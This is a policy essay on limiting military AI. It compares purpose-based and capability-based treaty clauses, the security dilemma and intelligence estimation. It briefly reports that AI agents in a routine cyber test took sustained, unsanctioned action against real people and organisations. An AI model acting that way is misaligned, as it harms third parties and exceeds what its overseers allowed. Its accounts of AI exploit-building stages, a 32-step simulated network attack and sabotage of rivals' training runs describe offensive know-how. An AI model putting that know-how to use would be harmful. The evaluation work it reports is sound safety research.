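# Restricting What Military AI Is For or What It Can Do

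## How one AI model comes to serve both defence and strategic ambition

Arms control for artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt by states to limit the AI work they most fear from one another, and so far it consists mostly of proposals. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both want AI in their armed forces, and neither is likely to give up software that protects its networks or sorts its intelligence reports. Each also worries that the other will use AI to gain a permanent lead. A limit acceptable to both would have to allow this routine military work while restricting attempts to gain lasting dominance. Such a limit is hard to write because the way developers build and use AI models lets one model serve both purposes.

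### How developers build and adapt a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model performs many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. The next stage, pre-training, needs the most computing. Developers run the data through a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

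A base model has broad knowledge and no particular purpose. Developers fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of medical scans. The same procedure with labelled satellite photographs would yield an assistant for military image analysts.

Running the finished model is called inference. Inference uses computing power but doesn't change the weights, which are a large set of numbers, so their owner can copy them and run as many copies at once as its chips allow. In the past few years, developers have trained models to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, so the same weights can now perform better or worse depending on how much computing power the owner uses for inference. Developers can also transfer abilities from one model to another through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs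 of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

An AI model is usually one part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, including GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and filters. Developers can add further software, known as scaffolding, that gives a model memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The result is an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight. Much of the difference between a civilian tool and a military one can come from the system's instructions, data feeds and permissions, while the model's weights stay the same.

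### Why specialised military software is giving way

Much military AI has been narrow, built for a single task such as recognising vehicles in photographs. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the boundary between specialised and general models as increasingly blurred, because general systems are taking over specialised functions.

Money is one likely reason the same model comes to serve both purposes. Private investment in AI in the United States passed 100 billion dollars in 2024, by an estimate the paper cites, while the US Defense Department was due to spend about 140 billion in 2025 on all research, development and testing. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. A defence ministry benefits from that spending if it starts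 from a commercial model, but has to pay the full cost of development if it commissions its own narrow program.

The other cause matters more to a rival. Pruet and colleagues observe that new models tend to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks together, so whoever first reaches one threshold of ability may be first to reach many. If so, a state that obtains a model that is better at defending its networks also obtains one that is better at programming, which makes up a good deal of AI research.

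The direction of this change seems clear enough, but its extent so far and its pace are less certain. OpenAI sells general models, and its paper asserts the blurring without measuring it. The paper does not cover image recognition or the last phase of targeting, and it grants that specialised models are already changing warfare, so an intelligence agency today may well read its satellite pictures with a narrow model. It also considers "spiky" AI, extraordinarily able in only a few areas, which would weaken the link between gains in one area and gains in another. Armed forces are slow to absorb new tools. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation and much less on the technology.

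The overlap is easiest to see in computer security, where defenders search programs for flaws to repair and attackers search for the same flaws to exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and it reports that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI. Persuasion's June 2026 opinion article *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Anthropic built Mythos as a general-purpose model, not as a cyberweapon. The article is advocacy, however, and the quotation doesn't specify how much access the model had at the start.

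### Why a state might sabotage or sanction a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for attacking a rival's AI work. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They write about superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

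Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state whose rival is racing to build an advanced AI system. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of the system, it could speed up all its weapons research at once. It might also learn to locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence good enough to make retaliation hopeless. In the extreme case, which they call a strategic monopoly, one state can impose its will on the rest. If the rival instead loses control of the system, every other state is in danger too. They argue that the first state's survival is at stake in both cases, so it has a reason to stop the project before it is finished.

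Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals also have the means to stop a state's bid for an AI monopoly. The mildest is espionage. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or weights to spoil the result, much as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Rivals could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the buildings, and finally wider hostilities. Protecting a data centre is much harder than attacking it. No one can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and they estimate that an underground one could take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Any state that bids for a monopoly must therefore expect its rivals to wreck the attempt, and should hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition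 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Mutual Assured Destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already exists and needs no treaty, only a shared recognition of the situation.

The nuclear comparison is looser than the name implies. A nuclear strike does irreversible damage, whereas a developer might be able to restart a hacked training run after some weeks. The attacker also has to know when to act. Pruet and colleagues point out that advances made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside, so the trailing state would have to decide whether to attack based on suspicion.

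Whether that state would want to attack depends on how AI ability turns into power. Pruet and colleagues consider a simple case with two nations, one ahead in AI and the other permanently behind. If the benefits of AI grow gradually with resources, the nation behind loses by attacking and can tolerate waiting. If the benefits come in a sudden jump that gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may leave the nation behind worse off than a war would. The logic of MAIM applies fully only if there is a jump. Nobody knows which case is real, but a government does not have to be sure of a jump to prepare for one.

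Sanctions are a milder instrument, and the United States already uses them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule meant to stop buyers from getting round US limits on chip exports by renting computing power in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives that amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rule's measure of chip power. These companies have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country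 under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule can also cover chips that a data centre has already installed, if the centre later begins to serve such customers.

### What a state has to leave alone

Neither sabotage nor sanctions can extend to everything that a rival does with AI. Every major power uses AI to defend its networks, to sift intelligence and to run its logistics, and a state that threatened to attack others for doing so would be condemning its own practice. Hendrycks and colleagues, for all their talk of sabotage, advise states to secure a supply of drones and to bring AI into command and control and into offensive hacking. China's armed forces have similar aims. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that they want AI to speed up military decisions so that they can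 act faster than an adversary. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, a much wider use of the word than that of Hendrycks and colleagues.)

Deterrence is another reason for restraint, because a threat only changes a rival's behaviour if the rival can avoid the punishment by behaving differently. If State B would attack State A's data centres whatever A did in them, the threat would give A no reason to avoid the most dangerous work. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable use, and to spare data centres that only run consumer services.

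A tolerated activity is a rival's AI work that a state decides not to treat as grounds for sabotage, sanctions or attack. Two states can make this decision by treaty, writing down what they will allow and agreeing on some way to check it. A government can also decide alone, by looking at what its intelligence services have found and choosing to do nothing. A one-sided decision needs no negotiation, but the other government may never learn what is tolerated, and the limits can change without notice. Hendrycks and colleagues think one-sided decisions could lead to agreements, because a state that could credibly sabotage a project would have the leverage to demand inspections and would no longer have to rely on spying alone.

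Some arrangements fall in between. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Trump and President Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said that the two countries would keep competing for supremacy in AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. The agreement implies that the two governments will tolerate a good deal of AI in each other's armed forces, but without a text it is hard to say what counts as a major operation or how either side would respond to a breach.

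### Two states and one model

In a hypothetical rivalry between two states, State A trains one large general-purpose model in a large data centre and copies the weights to run three jobs.

The first set of copies patches A's military networks. These copies work as agents with access to the networks' source code and settings, and they look for flaws, write repairs and test them. A second set, which A has fine-tuned on labelled photographs, reads satellite images and flags changes at airfields, ports and missile bases, many of them in State B. The remaining copies do AI research. They write training code, run experiments and propose better designs for A's next model, while A's scientists choose the questions and review the results. If A took its scientists out of this work altogether, the research would become fully autonomous, with AI systems designing their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues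 call this an intelligence recursion and regard it as a possible route to strategic monopoly, though people disagree about whether a rival should draw its red line there.

A can shift effort among the three jobs without building anything. Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments track how long a country would take to bring its computing capacity into use for a national purpose after deciding to do so. Their proposal concerns whole economies, but the change could be quick inside A's data centre because every job runs on the same kind of chip and uses the same model weights.

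B has satellites, some human sources and A's public statements, so it knows roughly how big the data centre is and has heard of all three jobs, but it cannot see which copies are doing which job. B must decide how much of A's AI activity to tolerate, and A would like to know the answer in advance. B could use a purpose criterion, which allows or forbids an AI activity according to what it is for, such as defence or intelligence analysis. Or it could use a capability criterion, which allows or forbids an AI system according to what it can do, whatever its owner says it is for.

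## What a purpose rule restricts and what a capability rule restricts

A purpose criterion applies to an activity, so State B could accept one of the three jobs that State A gives to copies of its model and object to another. Under a capability criterion, which applies to the model itself, A may do all three jobs or none. The two governments cannot use either criterion until they agree on what counts as a purpose or a capability, and each word has several possible meanings.

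### A sample clause for each

Drafters of a purpose rule could start from a treaty that already exists. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, quote the ban on blinding lasers in Protocol IV of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It prohibits the use of any laser weapon that someone designed to blind people permanently, whether blinding is its only job in combat or one of several. The protocol sets no limit on a laser's power. An AI clause on the same pattern could run as follows:

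> 1. Each Party may develop and use AI systems for civilian work, military logistics, intelligence analysis and the defence of its networks.
> 2. No Party shall develop or use an AI system for purposes that include guiding weapons, designing weapons or gaining lasting military superiority over another Party.

The rule says "purposes that include" so that A cannot escape it by giving a weapons-design model a second job. Few armed forces would accept the ban on guiding weapons, and real negotiators might drop it, but the sample includes it to give a clear answer in one of the hard cases below. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a broader clause of this type, the general purpose criterion, which covers every toxic chemical that a state does not hold for a permitted purpose.

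A capability clause needs more machinery:

> 1. No Party shall train, hold or run an AI system that can break into computer networks, design weapons or carry out AI research without human direction, at or above the levels in the Annex.
> 2. The Parties shall test each system with the further training and added software listed in the Annex.
> 3. The Parties shall treat as forbidden any model trained with more operations than the Annex states, unless tests show otherwise.
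> 4. This Article applies whatever the system's purpose.

### Declared purpose, actual use, design and user

The declared purpose is whatever the owner tells other governments. A declaration gives inspectors a statement to check, but it is easy to make, and if a rule depended on nothing else, A could comply just by filing one.

Actual use is what people do with the system, which is much closer to what worries B. It can also change quickly, so A's data centre could comply in the morning and be in breach by the afternoon.

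The laser protocol depends instead on the purpose for which someone designed the weapon. In AI, the most useful evidence of that purpose is in the training data. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include a hypothetical rule that restricts large models specialised for military purposes. They suggest that states could write it as a limit on data, for instance on training with weapons data. Such a rule would fit A's satellite-image reader, which A fine-tuned on labelled photographs. It would fit the base model badly because, while a laser weapon has a short list of combat functions, nobody designed the base model for any particular task. B could therefore argue that the model has every purpose, and A that it has none.

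Finally, a rule can be based on who the user is. The US rule on renting out advanced chips depends partly on the customer's country. A user's identity is usually easier to establish than what the user is doing, but it is a poor guide to purpose, because armies run hospitals and civilian firms design weapons. Lamberth and Scharre also note that private industry and research organisations develop most AI, so a ban on military developers would not cover most AI development.

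### Present ability, potential and proxies

In the narrowest sense, capability is what a system does today, as its owner has set it up. This depends on more than the weights. A model may refuse a request because of a filter its owner can remove, or solve a problem only when the owner spends more computing power on inference. A test therefore has to specify the filters, tools and computing power, or A could pass it by running a strong model under conditions that limit what it can do.

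Paragraph 2 of the capability clause is meant to cover a system's potential, which is what it could do after further training or with better scaffolding. The paragraph has to limit how much effort counts, because a large model could learn almost anything with unlimited further training, and the rule would forbid every large model. The Annex might allow testers a fixed number of training examples and a fixed number of weeks. If the allowance is too small, A can train the missing ability into the model after the test.

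Testing for potential is slow and can't begin until the model exists. States may prefer a measurable proxy for capability. The usual candidates are a test score and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Training compute has the advantage that the parties can estimate it before training starts.

Training compute can become a less accurate proxy for capability over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition database, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If general-purpose models followed the same trend, a developer could match a model forbidden today in three years with a sixteenth of the training compute, well under the treaty's limit. Other models may not follow that trend, but any fixed limit would need regular revision. Training compute also leaves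 out what the owner adds afterwards, such as scaffolding or extra inference. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that inspectors may confirm that a model stayed below a limit on operations or test scores without anyone having shown that the limit addresses the danger.

A rule can also use a physical feature as a proxy. Lamberth and Scharre consider states that fear swarms of small drones that attack people. A ban on "smart" drones alone would be hard to check, because a smart drone can look just like a dumb one. The states could instead prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they carry.

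### One worry in three clauses

A conduct rule restricts an observable act, regardless of the state's reasons or what else its systems can do. Rules on how unmanned warships must behave near other vessels would be an example.

The three criteria are easiest to tell apart when they address the same worry, such as an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without people. A purpose rule would forbid AI research that aims at lasting military superiority. A capability rule would forbid any system able to do AI research without people. A conduct rule would forbid running AI research with no people in charge. In the rivalry between A and B, A's scientists still choose the questions and review the results, so A complies with the conduct rule. A breaks the capability rule if its model could do the research without them. Whether A breaks the purpose rule depends on what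 its leaders want from the next model, which B can't observe.

### Intentions and capabilities in intelligence work

Intelligence officers faced a similar choice long before AI, between reporting what an enemy intends to do and what it is able to do. Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a declassified CIA article from the 1950s, describes the approach the US Army adopted after the First World War. The intelligence officer estimates the enemy's capabilities rather than its intentions, and the commander weighs each of his own options against every one of those capabilities before he decides. Officers had previously inferred the enemy's mission and reasoned from there, which critics thought involved too much clairvoyance. One instructor illustrated the problem with a German general of the First World War who changed his mind four times in a day and issued three different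 orders.

The advice was never as strict in practice. Smith, in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, another declassified CIA article, reports that some officers wanted commanders to prepare for every enemy capability as if its use were certain. He doubts that anyone competent ever did so. Britain could have conquered Iceland, which would have harmed American interests, but no estimate mentioned the possibility because conquest served no British aim. Estimators who left it out were already judging intentions. Kehm wants estimates to include both capabilities and intentions, with strict tests for evidence about intentions, because nobody can measure them as precisely as physical forces and an enemy may be trying to deceive. A later article in *International Security*, *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, is more pessimistic, arguing that neither a state's domestic character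 nor its behaviour is a reliable basis for judging its intentions.

The best-known criticism is that analysts who judge by capabilities and allow for the worst can overestimate a threat. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter the CIA published, Garthoff describes a US estimate from December 1957 that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. It had four. Analysts had little information and thought it prudent to err on the high side. Garthoff's deeper criticism is that they treated the threat as fixed, although Soviet forces were partly a response to American ones, so a high estimate could help cause the build-up it predicted.

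His missile example is stronger evidence against worst-case forecasting than against counting weapons. The 1957 figure was a forecast of missiles that did not yet exist, and it depended on how hard Soviet leaders intended to push their programme. Satellite photographs of the missiles settled the question in 1961. A rival's own declaration can also be useful. In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put his armed forces at about 3.6 million men. The American estimate at the time was 4.3 million, but a new study found that he was substantially correct.

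*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents to compare how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. One theory it tests, the "capabilities thesis", holds that observers infer a rival's intentions from its military power. The evidence better fitted Yarhi-Milo's own thesis, that leaders rely on vivid information, such as personal meetings, while intelligence agencies rely on the weapons inventories they are used to tracking. This suggests that in a dispute over A's model, B's agencies would focus on A's chips, while B's president would rely more on meetings with A's president. The study doesn't show that leaders were right to set the inventories aside.

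The intelligence distinction between intentions and capabilities only partly matches the two AI criteria. A purpose rule covers an activity rather than a government's intentions, so a government could run a genuine network-defence system and still plan to attack next year without breaking the rule. Smith uses "capabilities" to mean the courses of action open to a whole state with all its forces, whereas a capability criterion for AI applies to one system.

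Smith's distinction between gross and net capabilities is more directly useful. A gross capability is what a state could do if nobody opposed it, and a net capability is what it could do against likely resistance. The sample capability clause doesn't specify which it means, and a model that "can break into computer networks" on a practice range may fail against B's real defences. A gross standard might forbid models that pose little danger to B. A net standard would be fairer to A, but setting it would require B to reveal how good its defences are.

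### Seven hard cases

The table applies the two sample clauses to A's three jobs and to four other systems. It assumes that A's model exceeds the Annex level for breaking into networks and that fine-tuning has not removed this ability from any copy.

| Case | Purpose clause | Capability clause |
|---|---|---|
| A's copies that patch military networks | Allowed as network defence | Forbidden |
| A's copies that read satellite images | Allowed as intelligence analysis, although the results may also help A to choose targets | Forbidden |
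| A's copies that do AI research under its scientists | Unclear, because the answer depends on what the next model is for | Forbidden |
| A model that finds software flaws so that its owner can fix them | Allowed | Forbidden if it can also exploit the flaws at the Annex level |
| A small model built only to guide drones | Forbidden, whether the test is design or actual use | Allowed, because it has none of the listed abilities and took little training compute |
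| A very capable model used only for logistics | Allowed for as long as its owner uses it for nothing else | Forbidden |
| A model trained for medicine and then moved to weapons design | Allowed before the move. Afterwards forbidden if the test is actual use, but arguably still allowed if it is original design | Forbidden from the start if the permitted further training gives it the ability to design weapons. Otherwise allowed until it gains that ability |

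The rows for A's own jobs show why a strong state might refuse the capability clause. A would lose its network defence and image analysis because of an ability that it may never use against B. The purpose clause lets A keep both, but it doesn't settle whether A may do the AI research, the job B has most reason to fear. Research on a general-purpose model has hardly any purpose apart from what people later do with the result, and A's scientists may not know what that will be.

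The medical model is awkward for a different reason. The danger arises when the model is moved to weapons design. A capability clause with generous testing forbids the model both before and after the move, so the clause adds nothing when the move happens. Under a purpose clause, the move can change whether the model is allowed, but B has to find out about the move.

### How each rule goes wrong

A purpose rule typically fails by allowing a dangerous system that has a harmless stated purpose, even when the statement is true. A may truthfully tell B that its agents search A's own networks for flaws in order to repair them. A then complies with the rule while holding a system that could search B's networks if its instructions changed. The laser protocol has the same gap, since a laser built for another job remains lawful even if it is powerful enough to blind. The gap is wider for AI because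 a general-purpose model can do so many other jobs.

A capability rule forbids harmless uses, as with the logistics model, and misses dangerous narrow systems. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, and acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. A drone-guidance model could fall far below that scale and still kill many people.

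Adjusting the limit doesn't solve the problem, because the drone model ranks below the logistics model on any single scale of general ability or training compute. A limit low enough to forbid the drone model would also forbid the logistics model. The parties could instead add "guiding weapons" to the list of forbidden abilities and test for it separately. That would catch the drone model, but similar software might steer a delivery drone, and the parties could then tell the two apart only by their purpose.

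## Why a defensive or intelligence purpose may not reassure a rival

The sample purpose clause lets State A patch its networks and study satellite images of State B. One argument for allowing both is that software that repairs A's own systems does nothing to B, and a program that counts the aircraft at B's airfields does not damage them. Another is that a government that can see what its rival is doing is less likely to panic over a false report of an attack. Finally, no major power would give up network defence or intelligence analysis, so none would sign a treaty banning them. If these arguments are right, B loses nothing by allowing such work.

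Probably no state would give these uses up, but that doesn't make them harmless to B. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed enough ships to keep its sea lanes open and would not do without them. But any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, and the Germans knew that their colonies and merchant ships were at its mercy.

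### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) analyses the general problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening the neighbours, but governments seldom have such harmless defences available. The dilemma doesn't require hostility on either side, since it comes from what the other state's forces could do.

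The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Jervis measures the advantage partly in money, by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces able to attack. Together, the two conditions give four cases.

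| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | The dilemma is milder, because a state's new forces add more to its own security than they take from its rival's. Most periods of history resemble this case. |
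| **Offensive and defensive forces differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can keep to defensive forces and get some warning when a rival does not. | Doubly stable. Europe would have been in this position in the 1900s if its leaders had understood the weapons they had. |

A general-purpose AI model belongs in the top row, because B can't tell the copies that patch A's networks from copies that attack someone else's. When offence and defence can be told apart, Jervis expects that peaceful states can recognise one another, get a warning while an aggressor builds its offensive weapons, and agree to ban those weapons. None of these benefits applies to A's model. A can switch copies from defence to attack without building anything for B to watch, and a ban on every model able to attack would, like the sample capability clause, take away A's network defence.

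By Jervis's test, a weapon is purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. Fortifications are his clearest example because they can't move. Model weights do very badly on this test, since A can copy them and direct the copies at any network it can reach. The patches the model writes do much better, because a patch to A's server protects only that server. B therefore has little reason to fear A's patches and much more reason to fear the model that wrote them.

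It is harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence. Defenders can search their own code before anyone else does, but an attacker may need only one flaw that they missed. The answer may also differ between the two states. A, with a better model and quick repairs, might think that defence has the advantage, while B, with older software and a weaker model, sees itself in the most dangerous of the four cases.

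### Why a shield can look like preparation for attack

Under nuclear deterrence, a defensive weapon can threaten a rival. Neither side can protect its cities, so each relies on threatening to destroy the other's if attacked. The threat works only if enough of a side's missiles would survive a surprise attack. Suppose B has 100 missiles and A builds a shield that can stop ten. The shield would help A most if A attacked first. If B attacked first, 90 missiles would get through and the shield would hardly help. But if A attacked first and destroyed 90 of B's missiles on the ground, the shield could stop the remaining ten, and B could not retaliate.

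Jervis classes the defence of cities as offensive when deterrence keeps the peace. Some arms controllers of his time opposed interceptors around cities but favoured them around missile silos, where they would protect the ability to retaliate. The same reasoning helped produce the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Hendrycks and colleagues list "superweapons" that AI might make possible. Some, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure without warning, would let a state subdue its rivals while nuclear deterrence survived. A missile shield good enough to remove a rival's ability to strike back would end deterrence, and could give its owner a strategic monopoly without killing anyone. Such a shield is hypothetical and would have to be nearly perfect, since a single warhead can destroy a city, but a rival couldn't safely wait to find out whether it worked.

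The wording of a purpose rule matters a great deal. The sample clause permits "the defence of its networks". If drafters shortened this to "defence", A could put its AI researchers to work on interceptors. B would object that the clause also forbids any purpose that includes lasting military superiority, A would answer that it only wanted to protect its citizens, and both governments could be sincere.

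Even ordinary fortifications can worry a country's neighbours. Jervis cites a remark that Winston Churchill attributed to Germany's foreign minister in 1936. Once Germany had fortified its western border, the minister said, the countries of Central Europe would see that France couldn't enter German territory, and they would change their foreign policies. Although the forts were defensive, they would leave Germany freer to threaten its other neighbours. Network defence could have a similar effect if state A's systems became almost impossible to break into while state B's remained open. A could then attack B's networks with little fear of a reply in kind.

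### When intelligence calms a rival and when it alarms one

Better intelligence does sometimes make both sides safer. Pruet and colleagues note that a state that can't see clearly what its rival is doing may fear an attack and strike first, which is one reason for the transparency measures in arms control. If A's image reader shows B's aircraft on the ground and B's troops in their barracks, A has less reason to put its own forces on alert. Jervis counts warning systems as purely defensive because they don't make a first strike easier.

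Pruet and colleagues also describe the opposite danger. A government that understands its rival's position well may become confident of victory and take risks it would otherwise have avoided. Any benefit B gets from A's intelligence therefore depends on what A sees and how A reacts.

The most alarming information concerns forces that survive by hiding. B's mobile launchers and missile submarines deter A only while A can't find them. An image reader that flags changes at B's missile bases gives A useful warning when a launcher leaves. If it can also follow the launcher along the road and report its position within minutes, A has a target. The same copies could do both jobs with the same kind of photographs, and the main differences are what they track and how fast they report. Speed is a large part of what AI offers an intelligence agency, so improvements in warning may also improve targeting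 without anyone deciding that they should.

Submarines show how hard it is to separate defensive from offensive capabilities. Jervis thought submarine-launched missiles were close to purely defensive, because they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were poorly suited to attacking other submarines. Each side could build as many as it liked without endangering the other's submarines. The threat came from the ability to find submarines, so a peaceful state could show good faith by giving up work on detection. But Jervis thought a state has to study detection to know whether its own submarines are safe, and may need to hunt submarines that attack its merchant ships.

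AI could make the problem worse. According to Pruet and colleagues, three NATO countries and Russia rely on hidden submarines as a central part of their nuclear deterrent, and there is a long-standing effort to use AI to detect the faint magnetic traces of a hull and combine them with other signals. In their thought experiment, AI has sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the field has advanced as much as it would have in a century at the old pace, and the last of twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines has not yet gone on its first deployment. They say nobody can yet project AI's effect on science with any confidence. Still, a navy has to plan its submarines decades ahead, so it can't ignore the possibility.

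A clause that permits "intelligence analysis" covers both counting aircraft and searching for submarines. A rival would welcome, or at least tolerate, the aircraft count, but might regard the submarine search as preparation for a disarming strike.

### Finding a flaw to repair it or to exploit it

The skills used in network defence are hard to confine to defence, even though it looks easier to tolerate because A does the work on its own systems. Defenders and attackers both read a program's code, or feed it strange inputs, until something goes wrong. Both then reproduce the failure, find its cause and work out how much damage an attacker could do with it, which helps the defender decide which flaws to fix first. After that, the defender writes, tests and installs a repair, while the attacker turns the failure into a working exploit and uses it on someone else's machine.

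ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far AI models get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It doesn't measure whether they can find flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, used ExploitBench on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model first has to reach the faulty code and reproduce the crash, which a defender also needs to do. It then has to read and write the program's memory at will, take control of the order in which instructions run, and finally run code of its own choosing.

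Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% without ever reaching the last stage, which the strongest models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Defence and attack are therefore separable to some extent, since a model can reproduce crashes without being able to take over the browser. But A would presumably want the strongest model available for its military networks, and the strongest models can do both.

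OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use, and restricting who can use such a model may keep it from criminals. Neither measure would reassure B if A's government held the weights, because A could remove the protections whenever it wanted.

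Good defenders test their own systems by attacking them. A could reasonably order its agents to break into a copy of its own military network and report how they did it, which would be defensive work but also practice for a real attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body in the joint evaluation, has used advanced models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. It also reported in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A rival that suffered such an attack would have little reason to care that it began as a test.

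### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI has built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack without help. The network has four sections and about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model explores the network, exploits flaws, steals passwords or other credentials, moves from machine to machine and takes some programs apart to see how they work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model normally gets ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

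Results have improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. In the joint evaluation of July 2026, updated in August, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished in six and seven of their ten attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once.

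A model's performance depends partly on how much computing power it is given. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each doubling of the computing power used for inference added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. A state with a large data centre could therefore get more out of a model than a test with a fixed limit on computing power shows.

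These figures are weaker evidence about war between states than they may seem. Nobody defends the simulated network during the attack, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route to the database. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one success that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The test measures what intelligence officers call gross capability, and B's military networks should offer far more resistance.

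The results are more telling for models that a state offers as defensive tools. None of the tested models was a purpose-built weapon, and the evaluators disabled the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. B would also have to judge A's model without its safeguards, since A controls them. A model can write repairs without stealing credentials or extracting data, but it has to do both to test A's own defences thoroughly. If A told B that its agents were only defending A's networks, B would have to assume that they could also attack a poorly defended network.

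### What a promise of peaceful use is worth

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, because no promise would remove the danger of a strategic monopoly.

Hendrycks and Khoja are defending their own proposal for deterrence by sabotage, and they offer no evidence about what Russian officials think. Their claim also concerns only superintelligence held by one state, so it doesn't apply unchanged to a model that patches servers. But the reasoning behind it is older than AI and applies more widely. Jervis points out that leaders who sincerely want to keep the peace can't bind their successors, or even themselves, to keep wanting it. B might believe A's president today and still worry about who will control the model in five years.

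How far B can rely on a promise depends on how much harm B would suffer if A broke it. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria bordered strong neighbours and would already have been in grave danger by then, so it reacted to much smaller signs. Likewise, a state can accept some uncertainty about what A's agents are doing if its networks are well defended and its missiles well hidden, but not if its missiles depend on poorly secured communications.

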